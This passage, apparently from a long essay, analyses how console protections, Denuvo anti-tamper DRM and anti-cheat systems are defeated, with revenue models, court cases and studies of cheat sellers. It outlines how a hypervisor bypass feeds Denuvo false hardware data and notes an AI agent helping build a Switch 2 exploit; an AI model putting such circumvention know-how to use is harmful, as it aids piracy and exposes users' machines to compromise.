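The console may also have survived because fewer people wanted to break it. Microsoft offers a developer mode that lets owners run their own software, including emulators of older consoles. Many hackers say this is all they want from breaking a console.

The PlayStation 3 offers some evidence for this view. Sony let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and nobody broke the console for more than three years. Sony dropped the option from a new model in September 2009, and the first commercial hack came about twelve months later. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, pointed out that the Xbox 360, which had similar protection but no Linux option, had also lasted twelve months. He suspected that the PlayStation 3 would never have been broken if Sony had kept Linux. Fail Overflow agreed that Linux had been a deterrent.

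Steil's comparison covers about a dozen devices, and he conceded in the same talk that correlation is not causation. Several readers objected that piracy had motivated many of the breaks, and that the first Xbox 360 hack, on its disc drive, was purely for piracy. The time a device lasted is also an unreliable measure of how good its protection was. Nintendo's GameCube had weak protection but still lasted a year, which Steil attributed to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox.

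Microsoft also sold its games on PC, which further reduced the incentive to attack the Xbox One, because pirates could attack the Windows versions, which no special chip protected. Modern Xbox exclusives are few, and the PlayStation 4 sold far more units. Barr (2026) similarly argues in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* that Microsoft now has less to fear from piracy than Sony. He also thinks that attacks on the PlayStation 5 intensified after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028, which resembles what happened after Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3.

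The timing suggests that motive is only part of the explanation. In 2016 Microsoft opened developer mode to ordinary owners and began routinely releasing its new games on Windows. For more than two years before that, hackers had the usual reasons to attack the console but did not succeed, whereas the Wii had lasted one month and the original Xbox four. The hardware design probably explains most of the console's resistance in those early years, but its contribution after 2016 is much harder to judge.

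The PlayStation 4 had no developer mode and many exclusive games, which gave hackers strong motives to attack it. They broke its software repeatedly, but Prado knows of no public break of the hardware that its start-up checks rely on. Those motives may therefore have mattered more for the software than for the chip, though comparing two consoles can't settle the question.

### What cheap reverse engineering changes

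AI has already helped to break the software on a newer console. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reports that Sammy Hajhamid released an exploit for Nintendo's Switch 2 on 22 October 2026. He made it with the help of OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent (a model that uses tools and carries out many steps by itself). The exploit required an older game, which Nintendo then withdrew from its shop, and it stopped working whenever the owner switched the console off. Nintendo fixed the flaw in the operating system on 10 November.

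Sony has been updating the PlayStation 5 at a similar pace. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) lists security updates on 21 October, 2 November, 18 November and 3 December. Sony told players they needed the third to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which came out just afterwards. The known breaks reportedly work only on older firmware, so owners had to choose between keeping a break and playing the game. VGC does not mention AI in connection with these breaks, but Barr links the wider wave of console hacking to AI tools.

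In both cases the company could respond within days or weeks, much faster than the studios that waited ninety days to revoke a player's keys. Cheap reverse engineering will probably lead to more breaks of console software and more frequent updates, but an owner who never goes online and is content with older games can ignore the updates.

The chip's code, however, can be public without giving away its keys. In the Hacker News discussion, mike_hearn explained that somebody had obtained the Xbox One's start-up code by examining the chip under an electron microscope. The code was only about 19 kilobytes and contained no known bugs, so reading it barely helped. Gaasedelen had to build instruments to observe the chip and then interfere with it physically.

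AI could help interpret faint measurements or choose the next trial, but the physical work remains. FitzPatrick (2018), in *Anatomy & Impact of Hardware Attacks*, notes that hardware attacks take longer to develop, allow fewer attempts, may ruin the device and "just don't scale".

Suppose, in the earlier formula, that AI cuts C, the cost of developing a break, from $2 million to $100,000, and that each user would save $300. If the break is pure software and costs nothing to install, the number of users needed to justify it falls from about 6,700 to about 330. If it takes $600 of work per console, the fall in C makes no difference, because each user would still spend more than they save.

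But c can fall too. Hackers broke the Xbox 360 in 2011 with a physical attack that Prado says can be reproduced with cheap hardware, and Microsoft could fix it only in later models. Somebody has to design a cheap add-on device only once, and AI may make the design work easier.

AI also makes permanent mistakes more dangerous. Someone with an AI agent might have found a flaw like the first Switch's sooner, and Nintendo could not have fixed the consoles already sold. But manufacturers can use the same tools before they make the chip, and 19 kilobytes of code is small enough to check very thoroughly.

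Unlike a decrypted film, a decrypted game normally needs a console that will accept it, so every pirate has to modify a machine. That may change if AI can rebuild games for other hardware, as hobbyists have done with *Halo* for phones and browsers. The examples that Xbox chief executive Asha Sharma gave in October 2026 started from Windows versions. If people can do the same with games taken from a console, one person with one hacked console can supply everybody else, and the $600 that each of them would have had to spend is no longer a barrier.

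## Denuvo: copy protection that buys time

Publishers of Windows games cannot rely on a trusted chip like the Xbox One's, so they protect their games with software. Since 2014 the leading product has been Denuvo Anti-Tamper. Denuvo is an Austrian company owned by Irdeto, a long-established supplier of pay-television encryption, and its customers include Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026), Irdeto knows that it cannot defeat piracy and aims to keep each new game uncracked for weeks.

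Denuvo ties each copy of a game to one machine. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes the main parts. Denuvo takes a fingerprint of the PC's hardware, and its servers license the game for a limited number of machines. The game has to contact the servers periodically, and while it runs it keeps checking that the hardware still matches. Denuvo hides these checks, along with some of the game's own code, inside a virtual machine, which is a processor simulated in software. A cracker has to work out how this processor behaves before they can understand its instructions.

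Biddle and colleagues identified two weak points in any such design, the machine's identity and the code that checks it. For most of Denuvo's history, crackers attacked the code. The wave of breaks in 2026 came mainly from people who had found an easy way to fake the identity.

Many paying customers complain of stuttering and slower performance, which Denuvo denies causing. A game that needs an activation server will also stop working if the server shuts down.

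### Eleven years of breaks and updates

Crackers took about a month to break the first version of Denuvo in 2014. Even a month was unusually long, since a moderately skilled person could defeat an older disc check in an afternoon. Denuvo then upgraded its product, and over the next year and a half or so the main crackers almost gave up, according to Tom's Hardware.

Crackers caught up in 2017, and *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) reported that by October they were breaking new games within a day. A reader named M. Welinder commented there that a single day made the protection "commercially useless". He reasoned that a day without competition from pirates would earn a publisher less than the licence fee, extra customer support and angry buyers would cost it.

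Denuvo recovered by changing its code. TechPowerUp, a computer hardware site, reported in early 2018 that the Italian group CPY had cracked version 4.8 but that Denuvo already had a successor ready. Voksi, a cracker from a rival group, thought the new version different enough to call it 5.0. A silent update also added it to at least one game already on sale, *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite*. Around then Denuvo added a layer of obfuscation called VMProtect, and crackers again needed weeks or months to break the protection on a single game, until they caught up again in 2019.

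The period from 2020 to 2025 was the best for publishers. Apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo, first Empress and then voices38. Most protected games stayed uncracked, and the rest were cracked long after release. Some well-known crackers had feared that Denuvo would end game piracy.

Denuvo can renew its protection much as DirecTV could renew its cards. It can change its code for the next game, but a game that has already been cracked stays cracked. Over these eleven years, the protection period rose from a month to more than a year, fell to a day, and then rose again to months or longer. It depended partly on how recently Denuvo had changed its code, and probably as much on how many capable people were trying to break it.

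### Why so few people did the work

It is hard to earn a living by cracking games, because the first buyer of a crack can give it away to everyone else. Sellers of game cheats avoid this problem by charging for a service they keep updating. Crackers mostly give their work away and receive donations and a reputation.

voices38 is the best-documented recent case. Each release comes with a notes file containing addresses for donations in several cryptocurrencies. According to Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, a report on the German site Tarnkappe.info, the cracker has apparently spent donations on a variety of PCs for testing. Sobiraj does not say how much came in.

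The notes also show some pride in the craft. voices38 calls the cracks "old school proper releases" and has joked about freeing players from their "hypervisor prison", a dig at the rival method described below. On 5 September 2026 voices38 released cracks for five games, including *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Persona 3 Reload*, that pirates could already play through that method. The new versions run on any PC without memory problems, but someone who only wanted to hand out free games would have had little reason to make them. A group called RUNE went further that month by cracking *Assassin's Creed Mirage*, which voices38 had already cracked in March, and presenting its version as a proof of concept (Kicevski, 2026, *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*).

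A crack may be worth millions of dollars to players, but the earlier cost model counts only its value to the cracker, who receives a small fraction of that amount in donations, plus any gain in reputation. This probably explains why at most two people were attempting a task that hundreds of thousands of players wanted done. It also implies that reducing the work required could matter a great deal, because few people will spend three months on a game for a small reward, but many more may be willing to spend an afternoon.

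### What a delay is worth

The best evidence on the value of delay comes from *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a 2024 paper in *Entertainment Computing* by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina. Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022.

Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games is difficult because the two groups may differ in other ways. Volckmann's solution, as quoted by TweakTown, was to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If luck largely determines when a game is cracked, games cracked early should otherwise resemble those cracked late or never, and the difference in their sales measures the sales lost to cracking.

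WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) estimates that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with the protection intact. It puts the loss at about 5% for a crack six weeks after release and almost nothing at twelve weeks. Press accounts differ on the average loss. *Games*, from heise online, gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average of 19%.

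These estimates fit the earlier model of declining sales rather well. Suppose that sales halve every three weeks and that a fifth of the sales exposed to piracy disappear. The loss from a break t weeks after release is then

loss(t) = 20% × 2^(−t/3),

which gives 20% at release, 5% at six weeks and 1.25% at twelve. Three points are too few to confirm a formula, but this one is handy for rough estimates. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, a break on the first day costs $10 million. The first three weeks of protection save half of that. Weeks seven to nine save only $1.25 million.

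Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after about three months with very small losses, and might even gain customers who dislike it.

His method has several weaknesses. Steam does not publish sales figures, so he used the number of user reviews and the number of people playing instead. Both are reasonable substitutes because they normally exclude pirates, but neither shows what a buyer paid, so a copy bought at half price may count the same as one bought at launch.

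The assumption that luck determines when a game is cracked is also questionable. Crackers choose their targets and probably start with the most popular games, whose sales may rise and fall differently from those of obscure ones. The timing also depended on Denuvo's version. Most of the release-week breaks probably date from 2017, when daily cracking was the norm, so the 20% figure may depend on far fewer than 86 games.

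Finally, every game in Volckmann's sample used Denuvo, so his comparison can show what a publisher loses when Denuvo fails, but it leaves out the licence fee and the customers who never bought a game because it had Denuvo. A publisher would need to know both to decide whether to buy Denuvo.

### A cheap way to fake the machine

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a method that gets past Denuvo without taking it apart, explained how it worked and demonstrated it on *Persona 5 Royal*. The method uses a hypervisor, which runs beneath Windows. When Denuvo queries the processor about the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the query and returns false data that matches what Denuvo expects. Denuvo's code stays in the game, so this is a bypass rather than a crack.

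Microsoft's hypervisor on the Xbox One keeps a hacked game from taking over the console, but a PC owner can install their own hypervisor and use it against the game. Denuvo is poorly equipped to detect this because it installs no driver and has only the privileges of an ordinary program. KiriGiri, one of the bypass's developers, argued that Denuvo would never be able to detect it properly.

Crackers traditionally had to trace Denuvo's checks through obfuscated code, which could take months for each game. The bypass mostly avoids that work, so years of added obfuscation did little to slow it. The bypass also defeats some other DRM products.

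Other people soon applied the method to one game after another. *Borderlands 4* was the first notable release. In early 2026 they bypassed *Resident Evil Requiem* about an hour after it went on sale and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. They also bypassed older games that had long gone uncracked, such as *Assassin's Creed Shadows*. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that pirates bypassed Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before its official launch.

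By 26 April 2026 every Denuvo game except virtual-reality titles had been broken, according to a Reddit thread quoted by the news site GamingOnLinux. HotHardware reported the same of "every single-player, non-VR title". The claim came from CrackWatch, a community that follows cracks closely but clearly sympathises with the crackers, and it included bypasses as well as full cracks. However, a single counterexample would have refuted it, and many of its readers were looking for one.

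### The risk moved to the pirates

To use the bypass, players had to switch off Windows features that keep malicious software out of the kernel, the core of the operating system. They then installed a hypervisor that was written by strangers and had more control over the PC than Windows. An administrator of the forum where most of the work took place warned that a serious bug could give an attacker undetectable access to the whole machine, even if the hypervisor's developers were honest. Tom's Hardware thought at least hundreds of thousands of PCs would be exposed if the method became popular, and expected few players to bother switching the features back on after each session.

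FitGirl, a well-known distributor of compressed pirated games, at first refused to carry bypassed games because they required users to disable security features. FitGirl began carrying them after the bypass developers removed the most worrying requirement, although users still had to turn off other protections. FitGirl labelled the bypassed games clearly and promised to replace them with full cracks where possible. At the end of March, TorrentFreak knew of no major security incident linked to the bypasses.

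Because the bypass was inconvenient, Denuvo kept some of its value. Volckmann's 20% comes from a period when people who downloaded a cracked game could simply run it. If 40% of the people who would pirate a game instead of buying it accept the bypass on the first day, and the others wait six weeks for a full crack, the publisher loses 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. That is about half the loss from a clean crack at launch and about twice the loss with no bypass. The 40% is invented, and the true share probably rose during the year as the bypass became easier to use.

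Reports on the 2026 breaks, such as PCGamesN's, repeat Volckmann's estimate and do not measure sales again. Losses in 2026 may not have been as large as he estimated for earlier years. Opinions on piracy's effects still differ widely. Outlook Respawn, a gaming news site, cites the familiar arguments that most pirates would never have paid and that free copies can work as advertising.

### Full cracks at a faster pace

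Meanwhile voices38 continued to remove Denuvo in the traditional way. At the end of 2025 the cracker said their tools were maturing, as Flores reported in *Video Game Pirate Says Their Toolset For Cracking Denuvo Games Is "Maturing"* (2025). voices38 then cracked *Doom: The Dark Ages*, which was the first major Denuvo release of 2025 to lose its protection completely, according to TechSpot.

Pirates cracked *Resident Evil Requiem* 41 days after its launch. It was the first 2026 game to lose Denuvo entirely, according to Flores in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil* that the cracked version ran more smoothly and used much less memory. By Volckmann's estimates, a clean crack at that point would have cost Capcom about 5% of the game's revenue if pirates had not already had the bypass.

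Output from voices38 rose over the summer and reached five releases on 5 September. The next day another cracker, 0xZeOn, cracked *Far Cry 5*, though a group had first cracked that game in 2018. Notebookcheck pointed out that none of the six games had come out in 2026 and that the work was still technical and slow. The September cracks therefore cost publishers little, but they suggest that voices38's tools had become good enough to handle several generations of Denuvo, which would help with new games too.

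### Cheap breaking without AI

None of these accounts credits AI with the bypass or the cracks. Sobiraj says voices38 keeps developing tools and adapting them to different Denuvo versions, but he is sure that most of the work is still manual. He calls a program that could crack a game from start to finish totally unrealistic. voices38 has not published the tools, so AI may have helped, but no evidence of this has appeared.

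The 2026 breaks are therefore fairly good evidence of what happens when breaking Denuvo takes little effort, but not of the effects of AI. They come close to a natural experiment, in which one factor changes without a researcher arranging it. Denuvo's customers and the games' audiences were much the same in March 2026 as in the previous autumn, but the protection had become much easier to defeat.

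Both effects in the cost model appeared within five months. New blockbusters, which crackers had always wanted to break, lost the weeks or months of protection they used to get. Older and less popular games, which nobody had found time to crack, lost their protection too. By Volckmann's estimates, almost all of the money at stake was in the new blockbusters, because a game older than twelve weeks has little revenue left to lose to piracy. Cracking older products could cost publishers much more for other kinds of software, whose sales decline slowly.

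The bypass succeeded because it avoided most of the reverse engineering and left the user with the risk. Cheap AI labour would probably lower the cost of the reverse engineering itself, so full cracks would arrive sooner. If the full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* had arrived after one week instead of six, and the bypass had not existed, the formula gives a loss of 16% instead of 5%. Players would also have had no security warnings to discourage them from using the crack.

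### Updates, online checks and removals

At the end of March, Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated versions for the affected games. It promised that they would not slow the games down or require Denuvo to run beneath Windows, but gave no details. TorrentFreak suggested that Denuvo might detect an unfamiliar hypervisor from the values the processor returned or the time it took to respond. FitGirl suggested that it might check licences daily, which would annoy paying customers and might also fail.

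Irdeto's updates showed little sign of success that spring. Bypass developers needed a few days instead of hours for the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, according to TechSpot, and *Pragmata* was bypassed after the announcement. Outlook Respawn later wrote that Irdeto had so far failed to stop the method. By late September the most productive bypass group, DenuvOwO, had defeated the protection on more than 60 games. The updates may have slowed some of those bypasses, but they did not restore the weeks of delay that Irdeto's customers paid for.

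The publisher 2K has reportedly added a forced online check every 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. GamingOnLinux described the check and asked both 2K and Denuvo to confirm it. Such a check lets a server refuse to renew a licence, but the whole game is still on the player's machine, so a full crack can remove the check with the rest of Denuvo. Honest players can no longer play a single-player game offline for more than two weeks. HotHardware also warned that the check would harm game preservation if the servers close.

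Some publishers removed Denuvo from their games during the year. IO Interactive removed it from *007 First Light* about two months after launch (TechSpot, *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version*, July 2026). Capcom removed it from *Dragon's Dogma 2* in September, before an expansion due in October (Kicevski, *Dragon's Dogma 2 Removes Denuvo Before October's Dark Arisen Expansion*, 2026). Square Enix removed it from *The Adventures of Elliot* (PlayGround.ru, *Square Enix удалила защиту Denuvo из The Adventures of Elliot*).

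Publishers were already removing Denuvo from games before the bypass existed, sometimes around release day and sometimes long after, so these removals don't prove that publishers had lost faith in it. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Denuvo charges by the month or by activation, so a publisher would save money by removing it once the early sales are over. If the protection had been intact until two months after launch, the formula would give a loss of about 3% at that point.

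*007 First Light* suggests some continuing faith in Denuvo. IO Interactive added it only days before release, after it had begun taking pre-orders and about a month after pirates had declared every non-VR game broken. The company may have signed its contract much earlier, trusted Irdeto's promised update, or thought that the bypass's risks would keep enough pirates away during the first weeks. The available reports do not establish the reason.

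### Denuvo v. voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in northern California over 26 games. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them and relied instead on the ban on circumvention in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act lets anyone harmed by a violation of that ban sue, and Denuvo argued that the cracks damage its business of selling protection. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that, as far as TorrentFreak knows, this is the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in a US court. VGC also reported the case in *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

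Denuvo asked for damages and for an order against circumventing its product in any game, including future ones. The games it listed included recent hits such as *Resident Evil Requiem*, but most were years old, like *FIFA 20* and *Need for Speed Heat*. By Volckmann's estimates, cracking the older games cost their publishers almost nothing. Each crack still harms Denuvo by making its product look less reliable to potential customers.

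Surprisingly, the lawsuit's first result was that DenuvOwO, a group Denuvo had not sued, disbanded within two weeks. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) cites a member's message confirming the decision. The legal risk deterred this group but could not make the bypass method secret again. *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reported that cracks were continuing without the group, and one forum user suspected that the bypass's source code came with every release, which would let others easily carry on.

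Denuvo still had to find out who it was suing. Its complaint listed a Reddit account, a Discord account and seven Steam profiles that Denuvo linked to voices38. A cracker has to buy a game before cracking it, so Denuvo hoped the Steam accounts would lead to payment details. On 16 October the court allowed it to demand identifying information from Reddit, Discord and Valve, which runs Steam.

Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes the answers, none of which identified voices38. Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit raised eleven objections, some based on the constitutional protection of speech, and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for all seven accounts, but they had seven different email addresses, varying billing names and links to several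 countries. Someone had also deleted one of the accounts on the day the court approved the requests, which Denuvo took as a sign that voices38 knew about the case.

On 25 November Denuvo told the court that it had found neither a name nor an address for voices38 and asked for a 90-day extension, to 15 March, according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). Sobiraj expects the next attempts to fail as well. Denuvo wants to approach email and internet providers and is considering a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency addresses in voices38's notes as leads. Most of these steps would need further permission from the court or legal proceedings in other countries.

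voices38 had answered the lawsuit on Reddit with the words "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." The cracks did continue, with *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in late November, announced from a new account because the old one was gone. Even without a name, Denuvo may still win something. If voices38 never appears, the court could issue a default judgment, which Van der Sar thinks would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed and might frighten other crackers.

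## The market for game cheats

A cheat for an online game works only until the company that runs the servers changes the game or detects the cheat. The company can update the game whenever it likes and can ban a player's account or PC. By contrast, a crack for a single-player game keeps working whatever the publisher does next, so voices38 can release it and turn to another game. Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* shooters, expects the work of fighting cheats never to end. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) describes cheating as a problem that no single update, detection or tool can solve.

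As with a crack, one expert's work can serve many users, but a cheat may last only days or weeks before it needs an update. This makes a cheat harder to maintain than a crack but much easier to charge for, because a buyer can give a friend a copy but only the seller can supply the next version.

The main cheats for shooting games are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents behind walls. Both usually read opponents' positions from the game's memory. Anti-cheat software runs alongside the game and tries to block this, or to identify the cheater so that the company can ban them.

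### How sellers run the business

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) surveyed 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly from Europe and North America, and found that they worked much like ordinary online shops. The sites sold subscriptions lasting from a day to three months, accepted bank cards, PayPal and cryptocurrency, and often published customer reviews. Most had a status page showing which cheats were working and which the anti-cheat software was likely to detect.

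Some of these sites wrote their own cheats and others only distributed them. Activision says it has disrupted more than 375 reseller operations, sent more than 80 cease-and-desist demands and helped close 31 primary vendors (Burdette, 2026, *Activision publishes new RICOCHET anti-cheat update*). It also says that many cheats sold as different products are the same one with a new logo. If so, relatively few people do the reverse engineering, as in the trade in hacked satellite cards. In August 2026 Activision hand-delivered a cease-and-desist demand to a seller in Ohio who had charged up to £79.99 a quarter (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters*).

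A cheat seller's main recurring job is repairing the cheat after the game changes. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, explains that a cheat has to know where in memory the game keeps values such as a player's health. When the company rebuilds the game, those locations move and somebody has to find them again. One system described in the talk also gives each player a slightly different build and replaces it at intervals. The cheat maker then has to produce a version for every build or write a cheat that can find the locations by itself, which takes more skill.

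Half of the cheats tracked in the 2024 study went offline within a day of a small patch to the shooter *The Finals*. A larger patch a few days later, which also changed the anti-cheat policy, took five cheats offline for two to seven days while their developers repaired them.

Customers also need a reason to trust the seller, because they are installing a stranger's program on their own PC. *Malware Hidden in Call of Duty Cheating Software* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a news report about malware that criminals had advertised on a popular forum as a new cheat. Collins and colleagues found no evidence of malware or scams on the established sites. They thought this was because subscriptions earn more than robbing customers would, and because reviews soon expose a dishonest seller.

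Bans make cheating more expensive. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* reported in July 2026 that Activision had banned more than 263,000 cheaters since January. According to TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026), the company issued more than 70,000 hardware bans, which block a PC and not just an account, in August. Banned cheaters buy replacement accounts, some of them stolen, and "spoofers", which are programs that disguise the PC. Customers pay for these separately, but bans also hurt the seller of the cheat, because a customer who loses an account may want a refund, write a bad review or not renew.

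### What the Birmingham researchers measured

Sam Collins, Marius Muench and Tom Chothia of the University of Birmingham worked with Alex Poulopoulos of the University of Warwick on the 2024 study. Since no seller publishes accounts, they estimated revenue from web traffic:

monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visits that end in a sale × average price of a month's subscription.

Together, the 80 cheat sites had an estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in sales a year. These estimates are based on visit counts from a traffic-measuring service for August to October 2023 and the assumption that 0.7% to 4% of visits end in a sale, a standard range for online shops. Monthly prices for individual cheats ranged from about $10 to $240.

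The researchers checked the assumed range against three sites. On one site's Discord chat server they counted 1,681 customers online at once, within the predicted 1,045 to 5,971. They compared the 1,188 customers of a smaller site with the same range, apparently by mistake. The range based on that site's own traffic is 218 to 1,244, so the count still fits, but near the top. For the third check, they used payment records that the game company Bungie had obtained in a lawsuit. These showed 5,848 sales of one cheat in 19 months, while the formula gave at most 3,699. The true revenue of the 80 sites is therefore probably nearer the top of the estimate, and could exceed it.

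To score the anti-cheat software, the researchers ran 14 tests on each of 11 popular shooters in late 2023. Each test imitated one building block of a cheat, such as altering a game file or inserting code into the running game, and they tried it both in the menu and during a match. They counted an attempt as prevented if it failed at once, or if the game crashed or banned the player in the same session. They ranked the games in three divisions, also giving credit for severe punishments. *Overwatch 2*, for example, banned players for fairly minor offences and required a new phone number for each account. The software in the top division ran in the kernel.

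They compared these ranks with average prices at 21 sites and with the status pages of nine sites, which they followed for 37 days. In the table, 1.1 is the strongest rank.

| Game | Anti-cheat rank | Average share of time that sellers listed cheats as working | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1.1 | 50% | 17 |
| *Fortnite* | 1.2 | 70% | 29 |
| *Battlefield 2042* | 2.1 | 88% | 9 |
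| *Rainbow Six Siege* | 2.2 | 83% | 16 |
| *The Finals* | 2.3 | 83% | 17 |
| *Overwatch 2* | 2.4 | 74% | 10 |
| *Apex Legends* | 2.5 | 77% | 25 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | 2.6 | 72% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | 3.1 | 86% | 11 |
| *Team Fortress 2* | 3.1 | 100% | 1 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 3.2 | 98% | 3 |

Games with stronger anti-cheat tended to have a higher average cheat price (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and their cheats tended to work a smaller share of the time (−0.77). The number of people playing a game had almost no correlation with price (−0.10). The researchers concluded that strong protection raises the price of cheats because sellers charge more when they have to work harder.

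Even the best anti-cheat software did not eliminate the market, though. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, sellers listed at least one cheat as working throughout the 37 days, so a determined *Valorant* player with enough money could apparently always find one.

Because the sample is only eleven games, the true correlation with price could be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.99 by the usual statistical formula, and the correlation with working time anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.94. Prices for the same game varied so much between sites that a pattern appeared only after the researchers averaged them. The sellers write the status pages themselves, although customers would soon complain if a seller listed a broken cheat as working.

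For ethical reasons the researchers did not buy or run real cheats, so their tests did not cover software that recognises known cheats. They also left out server-side analysis, which some of the weaker-looking games rely on. Companies may also spend most on protection where cheaters are willing to pay most, which would explain part of the correlation between protection and price. I still expect most of the correlation to remain after accounting for this, because the patches to *The Finals* are direct evidence that changes to a game create work for cheat sellers.

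### Why estimates of the market differ so much

Intorqa, a firm that sells security to game companies, estimates the cheat economy at about $8.5 billion a year, with a range of $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion. The estimate consists of $3.5 billion for cheat subscriptions and $5 billion for related services such as spoofers and account boosting (SecurityBrief UK, *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant*, 2026). According to TechSpot, the $3.5 billion covers only 15 games.

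That is 48 times the top of the Birmingham range. Some of the gap arises because Collins and colleagues left out Asian sites, private forums and cheating hardware. They said the true number of cheaters was probably above their upper bound. But the average customer in their estimate paid about $35 a month, and at that price $3.5 billion a year requires more than eight million year-round subscribers. PC Gamer's *Hacks! An investigation into the million-dollar business of video game cheating* reported a guess by the game studio Bohemia Interactive that 1% of online players would pay to cheat. If so, the 15 games would need over 800 million players in total. Intorqa's figure therefore seems too high unless its prices or its share of paying players are several times higher.

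Estimates for China differ in scope. AFK Gaming's *The War Against The Billion Dollar Video Game Cheats Industry* cites a figure from the games company Tencent of more than 2 billion yuan (about $290 million) a year for cheat software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled Cheating Ecosystems* (2026) reports an industry claim of more than 10 billion yuan for the whole black market around games.

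Figures for the harm to studios also come from interested parties. Anybrain, which sells AI-based anti-cheat software, surveyed 250 developers in the United States and Britain. According to *Cheaterzy kosztują twórców graczy i pieniądze. Ponad połowa studiów odczuła skutki oszustw* (Berlik, 2026), 51% said that cheating had cost them players or revenue, and nearly half said that cheaters often got past their protection. Embark, the studio behind *Arc Raiders*, is an Anybrain customer. One of its engineers told GamesRadar+, in *Arc Raiders still has a cheating problem*, that the studio would need thousands of developers to counter an $8 billion industry. The engineer was probably repeating Intorqa's total for the whole industry, but a studio has to deal only with the people who attack its own game.

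### Lawsuits and criminal law

Selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, so companies have mostly brought civil cases, with mixed early results. A US court found in 1992 that the Game Genie, a device that altered Nintendo games as they ran, did not infringe Nintendo's copyright. Blizzard, the publisher of *World of Warcraft*, lost a copyright claim in Germany against the cheat seller Bossland. Blizzard then won about $8 million in the United States, where Bossland did not defend itself, and the company closed.

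To protect its shooter *Destiny 2*, Bungie has sued more cheat sellers than most game companies have. It won $6.7 million against Lavi Cheats. In 2022 Elite Boss Tech, the company behind the site Wallhax, accepted a judgment of about $13.5 million, or $2,000 for each of 6,765 downloads. In the case against AimJunkies, a judge at first dismissed the copyright claim because Bungie had not shown that the cheat was a derivative of its game. An arbitrator later awarded Bungie about $4.4 million, mostly under section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. In 2024 a Seattle jury also found copyright infringement, but awarded only $63,210.

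In circumvention cases, a US court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proof of loss, so damages grow with the number of copies sold. In May 2024 a federal court in California awarded Activision almost $14.5 million, plus legal fees, against EngineOwning, a German-based seller of *Call of Duty* cheats that had stopped defending the case. The court applied the minimum of $200 to each of 72,328 copies.

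EngineOwning had more visitors than any other site in the Birmingham sample and charged an average of only $13.80 a month. By the study's formula, it earned between $0.6 million and $3.4 million a year, so the judgment equals between four and twenty-five years of its revenue. A judgment that large would put a seller with assets in the United States out of business, but sellers elsewhere can often leave it unpaid.

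Collins and colleagues found that the lawsuits had a narrow effect. By 2024 all but one of the sites that Bungie had sued had stopped offering a *Destiny 2* cheat, but all of them were still selling cheats for other games. Wallhax was still getting about 45,000 visits a month in autumn 2023, more than a year after the judgment. Activision claims better results. In October 2025 it said it had "directly contributed" to the closure of more than 40 developers and resellers, according to PC Gamer's *Activision anti cheat team goes on another victory lap*. Nobody has checked how many of them came back under other names, which the trade in relabelled cheats makes easy.

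European copyright law is less useful to the companies. In *Sony v. Datel*, Sony objected to software that let players get past limits in a racing game on its handheld console. The software changed values in the console's memory while the game ran, but not the game's code. In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive on software copyright does not protect such temporary values, provided that changing them does not let anybody reproduce the program. The ruling leaves other claims open against the many cheats that also insert code into the game or get around its protection, and a company can still ban anyone who breaks its terms of service.

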